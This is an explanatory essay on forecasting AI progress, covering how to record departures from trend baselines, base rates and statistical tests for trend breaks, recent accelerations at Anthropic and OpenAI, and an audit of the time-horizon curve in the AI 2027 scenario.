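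A burnt-down chip factory would be a broken leg for a forecast of chip sales, but a feeling that researchers are about to find a better training method would not count as one. Researchers have found better methods throughout the period the trend covers, so the growth rate already includes their usual discoveries. The author would need a reason to expect an unusually large one.

In most scenarios, the event behind a departure has not happened yet. The author might suppose, for example, that a factory will burn down in 2028. Meehl's test then applies only to the step from the fire to lower chip sales. The probability of the fire is a separate question, because a fire is no more likely just because its effect would be obvious.

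Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) give a broader version of the same idea in *Golden rule of forecasting*. Their rule is to be conservative, meaning consistent with everything known about the situation and about forecasting methods. They started with a narrower definition, predicting less change when uncertain, but dropped it because a larger change sometimes fits the evidence better. Moore's law, one of their examples, had held for half a century, and they saw reason to think its causes would persist, so it would not have been conservative to predict a slowdown without strong evidence that those causes had changed. By this standard, a scenario in which AI progress slows needs as much support as one in which it speeds up.

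They found 105 papers that compared conservative procedures with others, and in 102 of them the conservative procedure was at least as accurate. This result is impressive, but the same three people wrote the guidelines and judged which papers supported them. In *Is there a golden rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) accept the main ideas but argue that the rule suits the average situation and that nobody should apply it automatically.

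Armstrong and colleagues would let experts adjust a statistical forecast only if the experts know about something important that the model leaves out. The experts should also know how the model works, estimate the effect of the missing factor before seeing the model's forecast, and write down their reasoning. *Judgmental adjustments*, from OTexts' online forecasting textbook, gives much the same advice. A scenario writer following it would estimate how much a chip shortage in a given year would slow AI before looking up the baseline figure for that year.

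Keeping a record of departures seems to help by itself. In an experiment that Armstrong and colleagues describe, 48 people reviewed statistical sales forecasts. Without special instructions, they changed 85 percent of them. When they had to choose a reason from a list for every change, they changed 35 percent. Their median error fell from 10 percent to 3.6 percent, though leaving the forecasts alone would still have been better.

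The kind of reason also matters. In another experiment, people answered general-knowledge questions and judged how likely they were to be right. Those who wrote down one reason against their answer made errors about 4 percent smaller than those who wrote nothing, while reasons in favour made little difference. The effect is small, but it points to a weakness in the forward rule, which only requires authors to argue for their departures. It would help to add a seventh entry giving the best reason to think the departure won't happen.

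### A complete list for a short scenario

The following scenario is invented, and so are its figures. The author fixes the baseline on 1 January 2027:

- The 50% time horizon is 50 hours and doubles every four months.
- The AI computing power sold each year grows 2.5-fold, from an index of 100 in 2026.
- AI companies' annualised revenue is $100 billion and triples every year.
- Better methods triple effective compute every year.

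In the story, an earthquake damages several chip factories in March 2027, and chip makers sell 40 percent less computing power that year than the trend implies. AI companies turn customers away, so their revenue only doubles. Their models keep improving as before. In July 2028 a new licensing law delays an important model by a month. In December 2028 a company releases a model trained by a new method, with a time horizon four times the baseline's.

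| No. | Date | Series | Baseline | Scenario | Cause | New, or follows from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2027 | Computing power sold (2026 = 100) | 250 | 150 | Earthquake | New |
| 2 | December 2027 | Annualised revenue | $300 billion | $200 billion | Companies lack the chips to serve everyone | No. 1 |
| 3 | 2027 | Yearly gain from better methods | 3-fold | 4-fold | None given | No. 1, by no stated mechanism |
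| 4 | July 2028 | 50% time horizon | 1,130 hours | 950 hours | Licensing law; the delay is temporary | New |
| 5 | December 2028 | 50% time horizon | 3,200 hours | 12,800 hours | New training method | New |

The third line records a trend break that the author assumed without noticing. The story doesn't state it, but it follows from the sentence about models improving as before. If the world's installed capacity at the end of 2026 is 1.6 times that year's sales, the shortage leaves capacity 24 percent below the baseline a year later. If the companies' training compute falls by the same share, better methods have to multiply effective compute by four instead of three to keep the time horizon on schedule.

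The next table gives the size and chance of each of the five departures. The sizes use m = 5, with K at 0.2 for chips, 0.3 for revenue and better methods, and 0.4 for the time horizon. Each chance is the author's guess, conditional on the lines above it.

| No. | Size in normal errors | Chance | Bits | Best reason against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2% | 5.6 | Factories could make up the lost output by December |
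| 2 | 1.2 | 50% | 1.0 | Companies could raise prices instead |
| 3 | 0.9 | 25% | 2.0 | Researchers have fewer chips for experiments |
| 4 | 0.3 | 20% | 2.3 | Companies could apply for licences early |
| 5 | 2.1 | 5% | 4.3 | The trend already includes past discoveries |

The scenario has five departures, three of them new. By size, the earthquake and the new method stand out, and the delay is too small to distinguish from noise. Measured in bits, however, the delay is a larger departure than the loss of a third of the companies' revenue, because the author attributed it to a particular law. A delay of at least a month from any cause might have a 60 percent chance, which is 0.7 bits. If the law has no other role in the story, the author could leave it out.

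The whole list comes to 15.3 bits, or about one chance in 40,000. Almost any story with this many details would be improbable, so the figure means little until the author compares it with another version. In one alternative, the chip shortage makes the time horizon fall behind schedule in 2027. The author estimates a 75 percent chance of that after the earthquake, so it adds 0.4 bits, while keeping the models on schedule adds 2 bits. The new version still has five departures but is three times as likely.

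## How often trends break, and how to tell that one has

An author estimating the probability of a departure can start with how often similar trends have broken before. The research group AI Impacts looked for technologies that suddenly leapt ahead of their trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

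### Sudden jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now raises it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump counts as 95 years. The group counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years "large". It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

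| | Ten years or more | Large | Large and robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 12 |

The ten events in the last column include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile. On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large, robust jump in any one year.

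These figures are closer to an upper limit than to an average, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). They had no formal procedure for choosing among them. A smaller bias lowers the figures, because the researchers examined some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it.

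Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the curve. The largest ships of Britain's Royal Navy made eleven jumps in tonnage between 1637 and 1876 relative to linear or exponential growth, but none relative to a hyperbola, a superexponential curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The hyperbola would still have been a terrible forecast. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) notes that it implied infinitely large ships around the late 1860s. Apparently, forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the Great Eastern, a giant steamship of that period.

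AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress, which doesn't suit AI very well. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, ten years of progress is about 28 doublings, or a factor of roughly 250 million. A fourfold jump would astonish most observers but equals less than nine months of progress. The base rate also depends heavily on whether the author counts by data point or by calendar year. AI Impacts found that 1.4 percent of new data points were large, robust jumps, so a series that gets eight new records a year would have about an 11 percent chance of one each year. Counting by calendar year gives 0.1 percent.

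Most AI scenarios need a change in the growth rate more than a one-off jump. Grace counted 15 trends out of 38 whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a warning that further fast progress may follow. AI Impacts gives figures for several of the changes:

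| Trend | Rate before | Rate after | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Book production, after the printing press | Doubles in 104 years | Doubles in 43 years | 2.4 times |
| Flight airspeed records, from 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 times |
| Highest superconducting temperature, from 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 14 times |
| Land speed records, from the first jet cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 times |

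It is therefore not unusual for a trend's growth rate to double when the trend breaks. How often a typical trend breaks is much harder to estimate, because the 15 cases come from a selected sample and from histories of very different lengths. Only two of the 38 trends, chess ratings and error rates in image recognition, concern AI. Neither made a jump of ten years, but the image recognition comparison rests on only two years of earlier results.

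### Testing for a bend

To check whether a growth rate has changed, a statistician can fit a line with one bend in it:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − s).

Here t is the date and s is the date of the bend. The slope is b before the bend and b + c after it. For exponential growth, y is the logarithm of the quantity. Adding a bend can never make the fit worse, so the test is whether the bend improves the fit by more than chance would.

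The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. It compares one line through all the data with two separate lines, one on each side of a date that the statistician has chosen beforehand. If E₁ is the sum of squared errors for the single line, E₂ is the sum for the two lines and n is the number of points, the test statistic is

F = [(E₁ − E₂) / 2] / [E₂ / (n − 4)].

The same improvement in fit can be much stronger evidence of a trend break in a longer record. Suppose fitting two lines instead of one halves the sum of squared errors, from 120 to 60. With 12 models, F is 30/7.5 = 4.0, just below the 4.5 required for significance at the 5 percent level. With 24 models, F is 10, well above the required 3.5.

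People usually pick the break date by looking at the chart for where the line seems to bend, but Chow's thresholds assume the date was chosen without looking at the data. If someone tries every date except those near the ends and keeps the best one, a test meant to give false alarms 5 percent of the time gives them roughly 30 percent of the time. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a method that addresses this problem for data with an unknown number of breaks at unknown dates. It finds the dates that leave the smallest total error for one break, then for two, and so on. At each stage it tests whether another break improves the fit enough, using stricter thresholds that account for the search.

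Such methods usually ignore candidate dates in about the first and last 15 percent of the record, because a line through a handful of points can have almost any slope. This is a handicap because scenario writers care most about recent bends. The next table shows how quickly the uncertainty shrinks. It uses an invented index that rises 15 points a year and then 30 points a year, with a new model every two months and a typical error of 3 points in each score.

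| Months since the bend | Models | Typical error in the new slope | Size of the change, in typical errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 4 | 8.0 points a year | 1.9 |
| 12 | 7 | 3.4 points a year | 4.4 |
| 18 | 10 | 2.0 points a year | 7.6 |
| 24 | 13 | 1.3 points a year | 11 |

After six months, four models can't reliably distinguish a doubled growth rate from an unchanged one. After a year, seven models can.

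Both the table and the Chow test assume that each model's error is independent of the previous model's. But in Farmer and Lafond's random walk, shocks accumulate, so one lucky year raises every later point and can look like a bend in the trend. People also tend to run the test just after an impressive release, when the newest point is most likely to be too high.

The chance that a detected break is real depends on both the base rate of breaks and the accuracy of the test. The table gives this chance, assuming that a series has a 5 percent chance of breaking in a given year and that the test detects 80 percent of real breaks.

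| Positive results | False alarms 5% of the time | False alarms 30% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One series | 46% | 12% |
| Two independent series | 93% | 27% |

A second series helps a great deal when the tests are strict and the two series are independent. Scores for the same models on two similar benchmarks are not independent.

### The speed-up of 2024

The AI trend break with the longest record after it is in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that the leading models' scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time developers introduced reasoning models. Scores rose at one roughly constant rate before the change and another after it.

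The growth rate of time horizons also roughly doubled. According to *METR Time Horizons*, they grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since, an increase from 1.6 to 3.3 doublings a year. The two series test many of the same models and both lean towards programming, but they use different tasks and scoring methods. Models released over more than two years since the change have also stayed close to the faster trend.

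Combined series like these also need to be checked part by part, because a total can speed up when none of its parts does. In Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of leading AI companies grows 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold all along. The total accelerated without a trend break at either company, because the faster-growing one was becoming a larger part of it.

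A frontier series, which tracks whichever model is best at the time, can mislead in a similar way. When one company's steeper line crosses another's, the frontier bends even if both lines are straight. Grace describes the same pattern in the record speed of weapons crossing the Atlantic. Rockets had been improving faster than planes for some time, and the record jumped once rockets could fly far enough to cross the ocean.

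The ECI bend of 2024 was a real change in at least one company's trend. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread of comments, splits the index by company and finds that the acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models overtook everyone else's and became the frontier for a while. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024. An author who used the frontier's new growth rate in a 2025 scenario about Anthropic would have assumed an acceleration that Anthropic's own models had not shown.

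### Anthropic since October 2025

METR published its assessment of research at Anthropic on 5 November 2026. The company gave METR access to internal data, including training measures, benchmark scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The 1.9-fold estimate in the title of EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) is in line with METR's broader conclusion of a rough doubling, which had a wide margin of error.

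The result depends on which models are included in the fit. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could also be consistent with Anthropic making one large step with Claude Mythos and otherwise keeping its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule that out. Adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with an AI's help and found that a step and a bend fit quite well together. With a jump at Mythos, the later slope is only 1.63 times the earlier one. If the steeper line starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to allow time for the model to affect research, the ratio is 1.69. dprkay also warns that the error bars are very large and that the pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected. These refits do at least show that part of the 1.9 may be a change of level.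 A scenario that extends the new slope to 2028 would be too fast if it treated a single jump as lasting growth.

The speed-up could have several causes. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises METR's view that a mix of factors may have started the acceleration, but that AI's contribution to research is probably the large majority of the reason it continues. METR could not publish its reasons, and Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, had not seen them. According to dprkay, METR was confident that training compute had not simply begun to grow faster, and two of the eleven researchers it quoted mentioned hiring as a major factor.

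Cotra estimates how much AI would have to help Anthropic's researchers to double the pace of progress. Training compute supplies part of the growth in effective compute and has kept its old pace, so better methods must supply all of the extra growth. Take the earlier example, in which compute grows fivefold a year and better methods add a factor of three:

1. Effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At twice the pace it grows 15 × 15 = 225-fold.
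2. Compute still supplies a factor of five, so better methods have to supply 225/5 = 45.
3. A factor of 45 contains about 3.5 times as many doublings as a factor of three, so methods have to improve about 3.5 times as fast.

Cotra's assumptions imply a gain in methods of 2.5 to 3 times, which Cotra widens to between 2 and 3. Improving methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in methods, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally put the gain at about 12. The agreement is encouraging, but METR's earlier study of developers found speed-ups far below those people report for themselves.

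nostalgebraist proposes a simpler explanation. In late 2025, Anthropic's slope in the ordinary ECI suddenly became about twice as steep, much as OpenAI's had in 2024. The frontier as a whole did not speed up twice and end up four times as fast. Each company had a single speed-up, and the second could be large-scale reinforcement learning arriving later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI doing research, since the coding agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

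This reading fits the public scores with one known cause instead of two. But Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before METR's bend, so nostalgebraist's reading works only if the company scaled up the method later. The reading also can't account for the evidence Anthropic redacted from the assessment, although METR disclosed that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

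If the speedup is a one-off gain from reinforcement learning, the slope should hold steady and then fall as companies run out of room to scale the method, whereas if AI is speeding up its own development, the slope should keep getting steeper. dprkay suspects that it has already steepened, from about 1.5 times the old pace during much of 2026 to about twice the old pace more recently, but this is a guess from a few noisy data points.

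The size and cause of the break also matter for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra paraphrases this threshold as capabilities advancing twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

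### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Three weeks later METR analysed a much sharper bend. OpenAI had published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same set of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish technology site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

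Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses among when it predicts the next token. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity had been falling about 2 percent a year and then began to fall about 14 percent a year. Loss is usually expected to fall more slowly as it approaches a floor, so even a constant slope would have been better than expected. By AI Impacts' measure, nine months at the new rate equal 5.3 years at the old one, which puts progress about four and a half years ahead of the old trend. That gain would be too small for AI Impacts' list even if it had come in one step.

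*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) treats the chart as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining still works. The AI Futures Project also found the chart striking, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls the acceleration remarkable.

Part of the bend could come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and GPT-4o's loss looks too high next to GPT-4's. That would make the early years look flatter than they were and exaggerate the bend, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026. Mowshowitz also mentions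 the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact, and doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of code.

A more damaging objection is that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, which was larger than the models released around it, did about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. So some of the improvement in 2026 only brought OpenAI back to the level it had already reached with GPT-4.5.

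gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, builds an explanation on this. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming together at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, long enough for another large training run, which outsiders think takes three or four months. The company could therefore have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary discoveries by people, and used computing power that it had not previously managed to exploit. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis that any more dramatic account has to beat.

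AI Impacts does not count a jump when a technology stalls for a century and then makes all the progress expected in that time, because its method subtracts the years that actually passed. The same approach would average OpenAI's stall and recovery together. The loss fell by about 0.07 up to February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the next nine months, a total of 0.19 over roughly four years, or a little under 0.05 a year. On gw's account, the slope should fall back towards roughly this rate once the backlog runs out. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the slope should stay near 0.156 a year or get steeper.

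Anthropic's loss curve, which its chief science officer published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), offers a partial test. Anthropic's loss also falls over time. According to METR, as reported by Techkoll, it seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different data, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

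Anthropic hadn't stalled, and its curve bends less than OpenAI's, which supports gw's view on the size of OpenAI's bend. But OpenAI's recovery can't explain why Anthropic's loss sped up at all. If Anthropic's smaller acceleration is real, a cause that the companies share, such as better methods or help from AI, may account for it.

### Why loss bent and capability scores did not

Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) bends at the date when OpenAI's base models may have begun improving seven times as fast, although one might expect capability scores to reflect such a change. The MCI is METR's own combined score, which Kinniment and colleagues used in their November update. On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested a reason for the missing bend in a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. According to Techkoll's summary of their idea,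 models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output, such as a long stretch of reasoning before an answer. Progress in the second ability can raise benchmark scores when loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models have drawn on the two abilities in different proportions over time.

Someone who tracked only loss would have missed the speed-up of 2024. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Most of that gain came after pretraining. Techkoll quotes Kaplan as saying that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capabilities but barely changed loss.

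The explanation is less convincing for 2026. For the ECI to stay on a straight line while loss improved much faster, progress in using output would have had to slow down at the same time and by about the right amount. That could have happened if OpenAI had nearly exhausted the quick gains from reinforcement learning when it got pretraining working again, but it would be a coincidence. dprkay raises the possibility that ECI scores in general tend to form straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models. If so, a break that is visible in loss might not show up in a capability index. Alternatively, a few hundredths of a point of loss on OpenAI's code may have little effect on what a finished model can do.

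The disagreement between the series may soon affect policy. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the data to argue that companies should agree on limits on loss and not cross them until they can monitor AI well enough. Lorica reports that Anthropic objected because developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning. If a scenario includes such an agreement, loss could flatten while the ECI stays on trend, so its author would have to record departures for each series separately.

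### When to redraw the baseline

An author who redraws the baseline after every impressive model will follow noise. One who never redraws it will keep recording as a departure something that has been normal for years. The following rule is a proposal that uses the tests and cases above:

1. **Time.** Wait until at least a year after the suspected bend, and until the change in slope is several times its typical error. A noisy series or one with few models needs longer.
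2. **Series.** Look for the break in at least two series that rely on different measurements. If a series combines several companies, check each company separately.
3. **Cause.** Name a cause that people can observe without looking at the trend itself, that began at about the right time, and whose future the author can assess.

If all three conditions hold, the new trend replaces the old one. If enough time has passed but the series or the cause is still in doubt, the author uses both baselines throughout the scenario. If less than a year has passed, the author keeps the old baseline and records any continuation of the new pace as a departure. The author can still give that departure a high probability.

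Researchers at AI Impacts might accept a new growth rate after several years of surprisingly fast progress. Waiting one year instead is a compromise, because AI scenarios often cover only three or four years.

| Suspected break | Time by December 2026 | Series | Cause | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECI, 2024 | Over two years | ECI and time horizons | Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning | New |
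| Anthropic, October 2025 | Just over a year | ECI and AECI, which share a method; other evidence redacted | AI research, or reinforcement learning arriving late | Both |
| OpenAI's loss, February 2026 | Ten months | OpenAI's loss and, less clearly, Anthropic's | AI research, or recovery from a stall | Old, with a review in February 2027 |

The cause of a break also determines how long the new trend should last. For the 2024 break, the limits on scaling reinforcement learning are a reason to use the gradually slowing baseline described earlier. For Anthropic, the faster baseline could reasonably steepen if AI is the cause and should flatten if nostalgebraist is right, so the author needs to say which explanation they are assuming.

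The rule also applies to slowdowns, and OpenAI's loss shows why one condition isn't enough. By late 2025 the loss had barely improved since GPT-4, apart from GPT-4.5. That was easily long enough to satisfy the first condition, and someone inside the company could have redrawn the baseline as almost flat, which would have been badly wrong within months. The second condition would have counted against redrawing it, because Anthropic's loss was still falling and capability scores were rising fast. If gw is right, the third would have too, because failed training runs are a problem a company can fix.

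## Auditing a fast scenario: AI 2027

Readers can apply the forward rule to a scenario that was written without it, but they have to reconstruct the baseline themselves. AI 2027 is a good scenario to practise on because its figures, reasoning and code are public, and twenty months have passed since its publication.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Its AI takes over coding in March 2027, and by December the company has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. The authors aimed for predictive accuracy. They wrote the story one period at a time up to the ending, then scrapped it and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people.

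When the AI 2027 team published the scenario in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the kind of events it describes, but their median dates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". On that reading, events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least as fast, which is 2.3 bits of surprisal.

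### A procedure for readers

1. List every dated quantity in the scenario with its unit, including those in charts and footnotes.
2. Turn each pair of values in the same series into a growth rate. If Q₁ becomes Q₂ after t months, the doubling time is t × ln 2 / ln(Q₂/Q₁).
3. Compare that rate with a baseline built from data that the author could have had. Later data can show whether the author was right, but not whether the argument was good at the time.
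4. Find the formula behind each curve. Calculate what it gives for dates before the scenario starts and well after it ends.
5. Separate the departures that the author announces and argues for from the rest.
6. Replace the unstated departures with trend values, one at a time, and see how far the outcome moves.

Some warning signs can help a reader decide where to start:

- A quantity jumps between two dates and nothing in the story causes it.
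- A curve follows the data up to the present and bends just afterwards.
- A large change in the starting value hardly moves the final date.
- The author gives a range for most inputs but a single number for one that matters a great deal.
- The formula gives impossible values for the past.
- A published chart doesn't match the rule in its caption.

AI 2027 and its supporting documents had all six.

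### Dated quantities

The scenario gives training compute of 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3, 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁷ for OpenBrain's Agent-1 in late 2025. Compute grows about 4.5-fold a year between the two real models and about sevenfold a year from GPT-4 to Agent-1. If it had grown fivefold a year after GPT-4, in line with Epoch AI's trend, it would have reached 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2025. Agent-1's training compute is 2.4 times that, a modest departure for a forecast of this length.

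The list also reveals small errors. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes a planned training run of 10²⁸ operations as a thousand times larger than GPT-4's, but the scenario's own figure for GPT-4 makes it 500 times larger.

Two other series in the scenario jump within about three months of its release. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out, and that the scenario had valuations of $500 billion by June 2025. That is a rise of two-thirds in about two months, equivalent to roughly 21-fold growth a year. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October. The scenario also had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, which would have nearly halved the failure rate in about three months. The actual best score was 74.5%.

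Little in the later story depends on these two jumps, but they are useful to an auditor because they show that AI 2027 predicts an acceleration right after the last data point.

### The departure that the scenario states

The main departure in AI 2027 is that AI speeds up AI research. OpenBrain builds AIs that are good at research, and they help it build better ones sooner. AI 2027 states this departure explicitly, explains the feedback loop and supports it with a separate document.

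In *AI 2027*, the models Agent-1, Agent-2 and Agent-3 make research 1.5, 3 and 4 times as fast as it would be without AI. AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* gives the figures for the rest of 2027. The last column of the table shows the doubling time of the speed-up minus 1, a calculation the forecasters later used for developer speed-up.

| Date | Stage | Speed-up of AI research | Doubling time since the row above |
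| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 5.5 months |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 | 3.4 months |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 1.7 months |
| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 0.9 months |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | 2,000 | 0.3 months |

Kokotajlo later estimated that developer speed-up doubles every five months. That estimate covers only coding, so the comparison is rough, but the scenario stays close to it until January 2027 and then departs from it completely.

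The dates follow fairly well from the forecasters' other assumptions. They estimated that getting from the superhuman AI researcher to the superintelligent one would take 19 years without AI's help. If a gap of G years remains and the speed-up rises smoothly from a to b as researchers cross it, the crossing takes

G × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

years. With G = 19, a = 25 and b = 250, that is about 3.6 months, against three in the scenario. The 19 years is much less certain than the arithmetic. The forecasters' 80 percent interval ran from 2.3 to 380 years, which would make the crossing take anything from two weeks to six years.

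### The departure inside the time-horizon curve

*AI 2027* bases its story up to March 2027 partly on a forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that does coding tasks thirty times as fast as a company's best research engineer. The company must also be able to run thirty times as many copies at that speed as it has research engineers, using 5 percent of its computing budget.

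The simpler of AI 2027's two forecasting methods extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon at 80% success. It starts in March 2025 at 15 minutes, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The initial doubling time is 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and the 3.5 months it found for 2024 onwards. This choice has held up well. Using its revised tasks, METR now estimates a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023.

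The forecasters then assigned probabilities to how the doubling time would change. Eli Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that it stays constant, 45 percent that it shrinks and 10 percent that it grows. Nikola Jurkovic gave 50, 40 and 10 percent, respectively. If it shrinks, "each successive doubling takes 10% less time".

The document gives that rule in words only, so titotal worked out the equation. Call the first doubling time T₀ and the shrinkage α, here 0.1. The doublings take T₀, then T₀(1 − α), then T₀(1 − α)², and so on. The time needed for n doublings is the sum of this series:

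t = T₀ × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α.

Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α).

The horizon after n doublings is H₀ × 2ⁿ, where H₀ is the starting horizon. Substituting for n gives

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)).

With α = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.58. As t approaches T₀/α, the term in the first brackets approaches zero, so the horizon goes to infinity. With T₀ at 4.5 months, that happens after 45 months, in December 2028.

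| Months from March 2025 | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 24 | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| 36 | 9,900 hours | 64 hours |
| 44 | 19 billion hours | 220 hours |
| 45 | Infinite | 256 hours |

The two curves are almost the same after a year, but after three years one is at about five years of full-time work and the other is at less than two weeks.

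This curve doesn't include feedback from AI research. The forecasters applied that separately to all three possibilities, so even their "exponential" case speeds up over time, and they later added a note clarifying this. A reader who accepts the argument about AI research could easily assume that it also covers the shrinking doubling times, but these are an additional acceleration.

The forecasters disclosed only part of the second acceleration. They included the 10 percent rule in a supporting document with a short justification, and noted in a box in the scenario that the trend might continue to speed up. But nobody had written down that the curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. The forecasters also gave no range for α, although the date depends heavily on it. The horizon becomes infinite after 90 months if α is 5 percent, and after 30 months if it is 15 percent.

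### How far the outcome moves

Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs was 1.5 months of work (250 hours), and Lifland's was ten years (20,000 hours). The curve with shrinking doubling times reaches these levels after 29 and 37 months, and the curve with a constant doubling time reaches them after 45 and 73 months.

The stated departure shortens all of these. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more compute, and that AI helps only with the algorithms. Overall progress is therefore 1.25 times as fast when algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, and twice as fast when they improve three times as fast. With the scenario's own speed-ups, the two years to March 2027 consist of ten months at the normal pace, twelve at 1.25 times that pace and two at twice that pace, which adds up to about 29 months of ordinary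 progress.

The table keeps the stated departure and changes only the curve. It assumes overall progress stays at twice the normal pace until the superhuman coder arrives. For simplicity, it leaves out the four months the forecasters allowed for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and the lead of about a month they thought companies' internal models had over public ones.

| Doubling time of the horizon | 250 hours is enough | 20,000 hours needed |
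| --- | --- | --- |
| Shrinks 10% each time from the start | March 2027 | July 2027 |
| Shrinks only after the horizon passes one week | October 2027 | July 2028 |
| Stays at 4.5 months | November 2027 | January 2029 |

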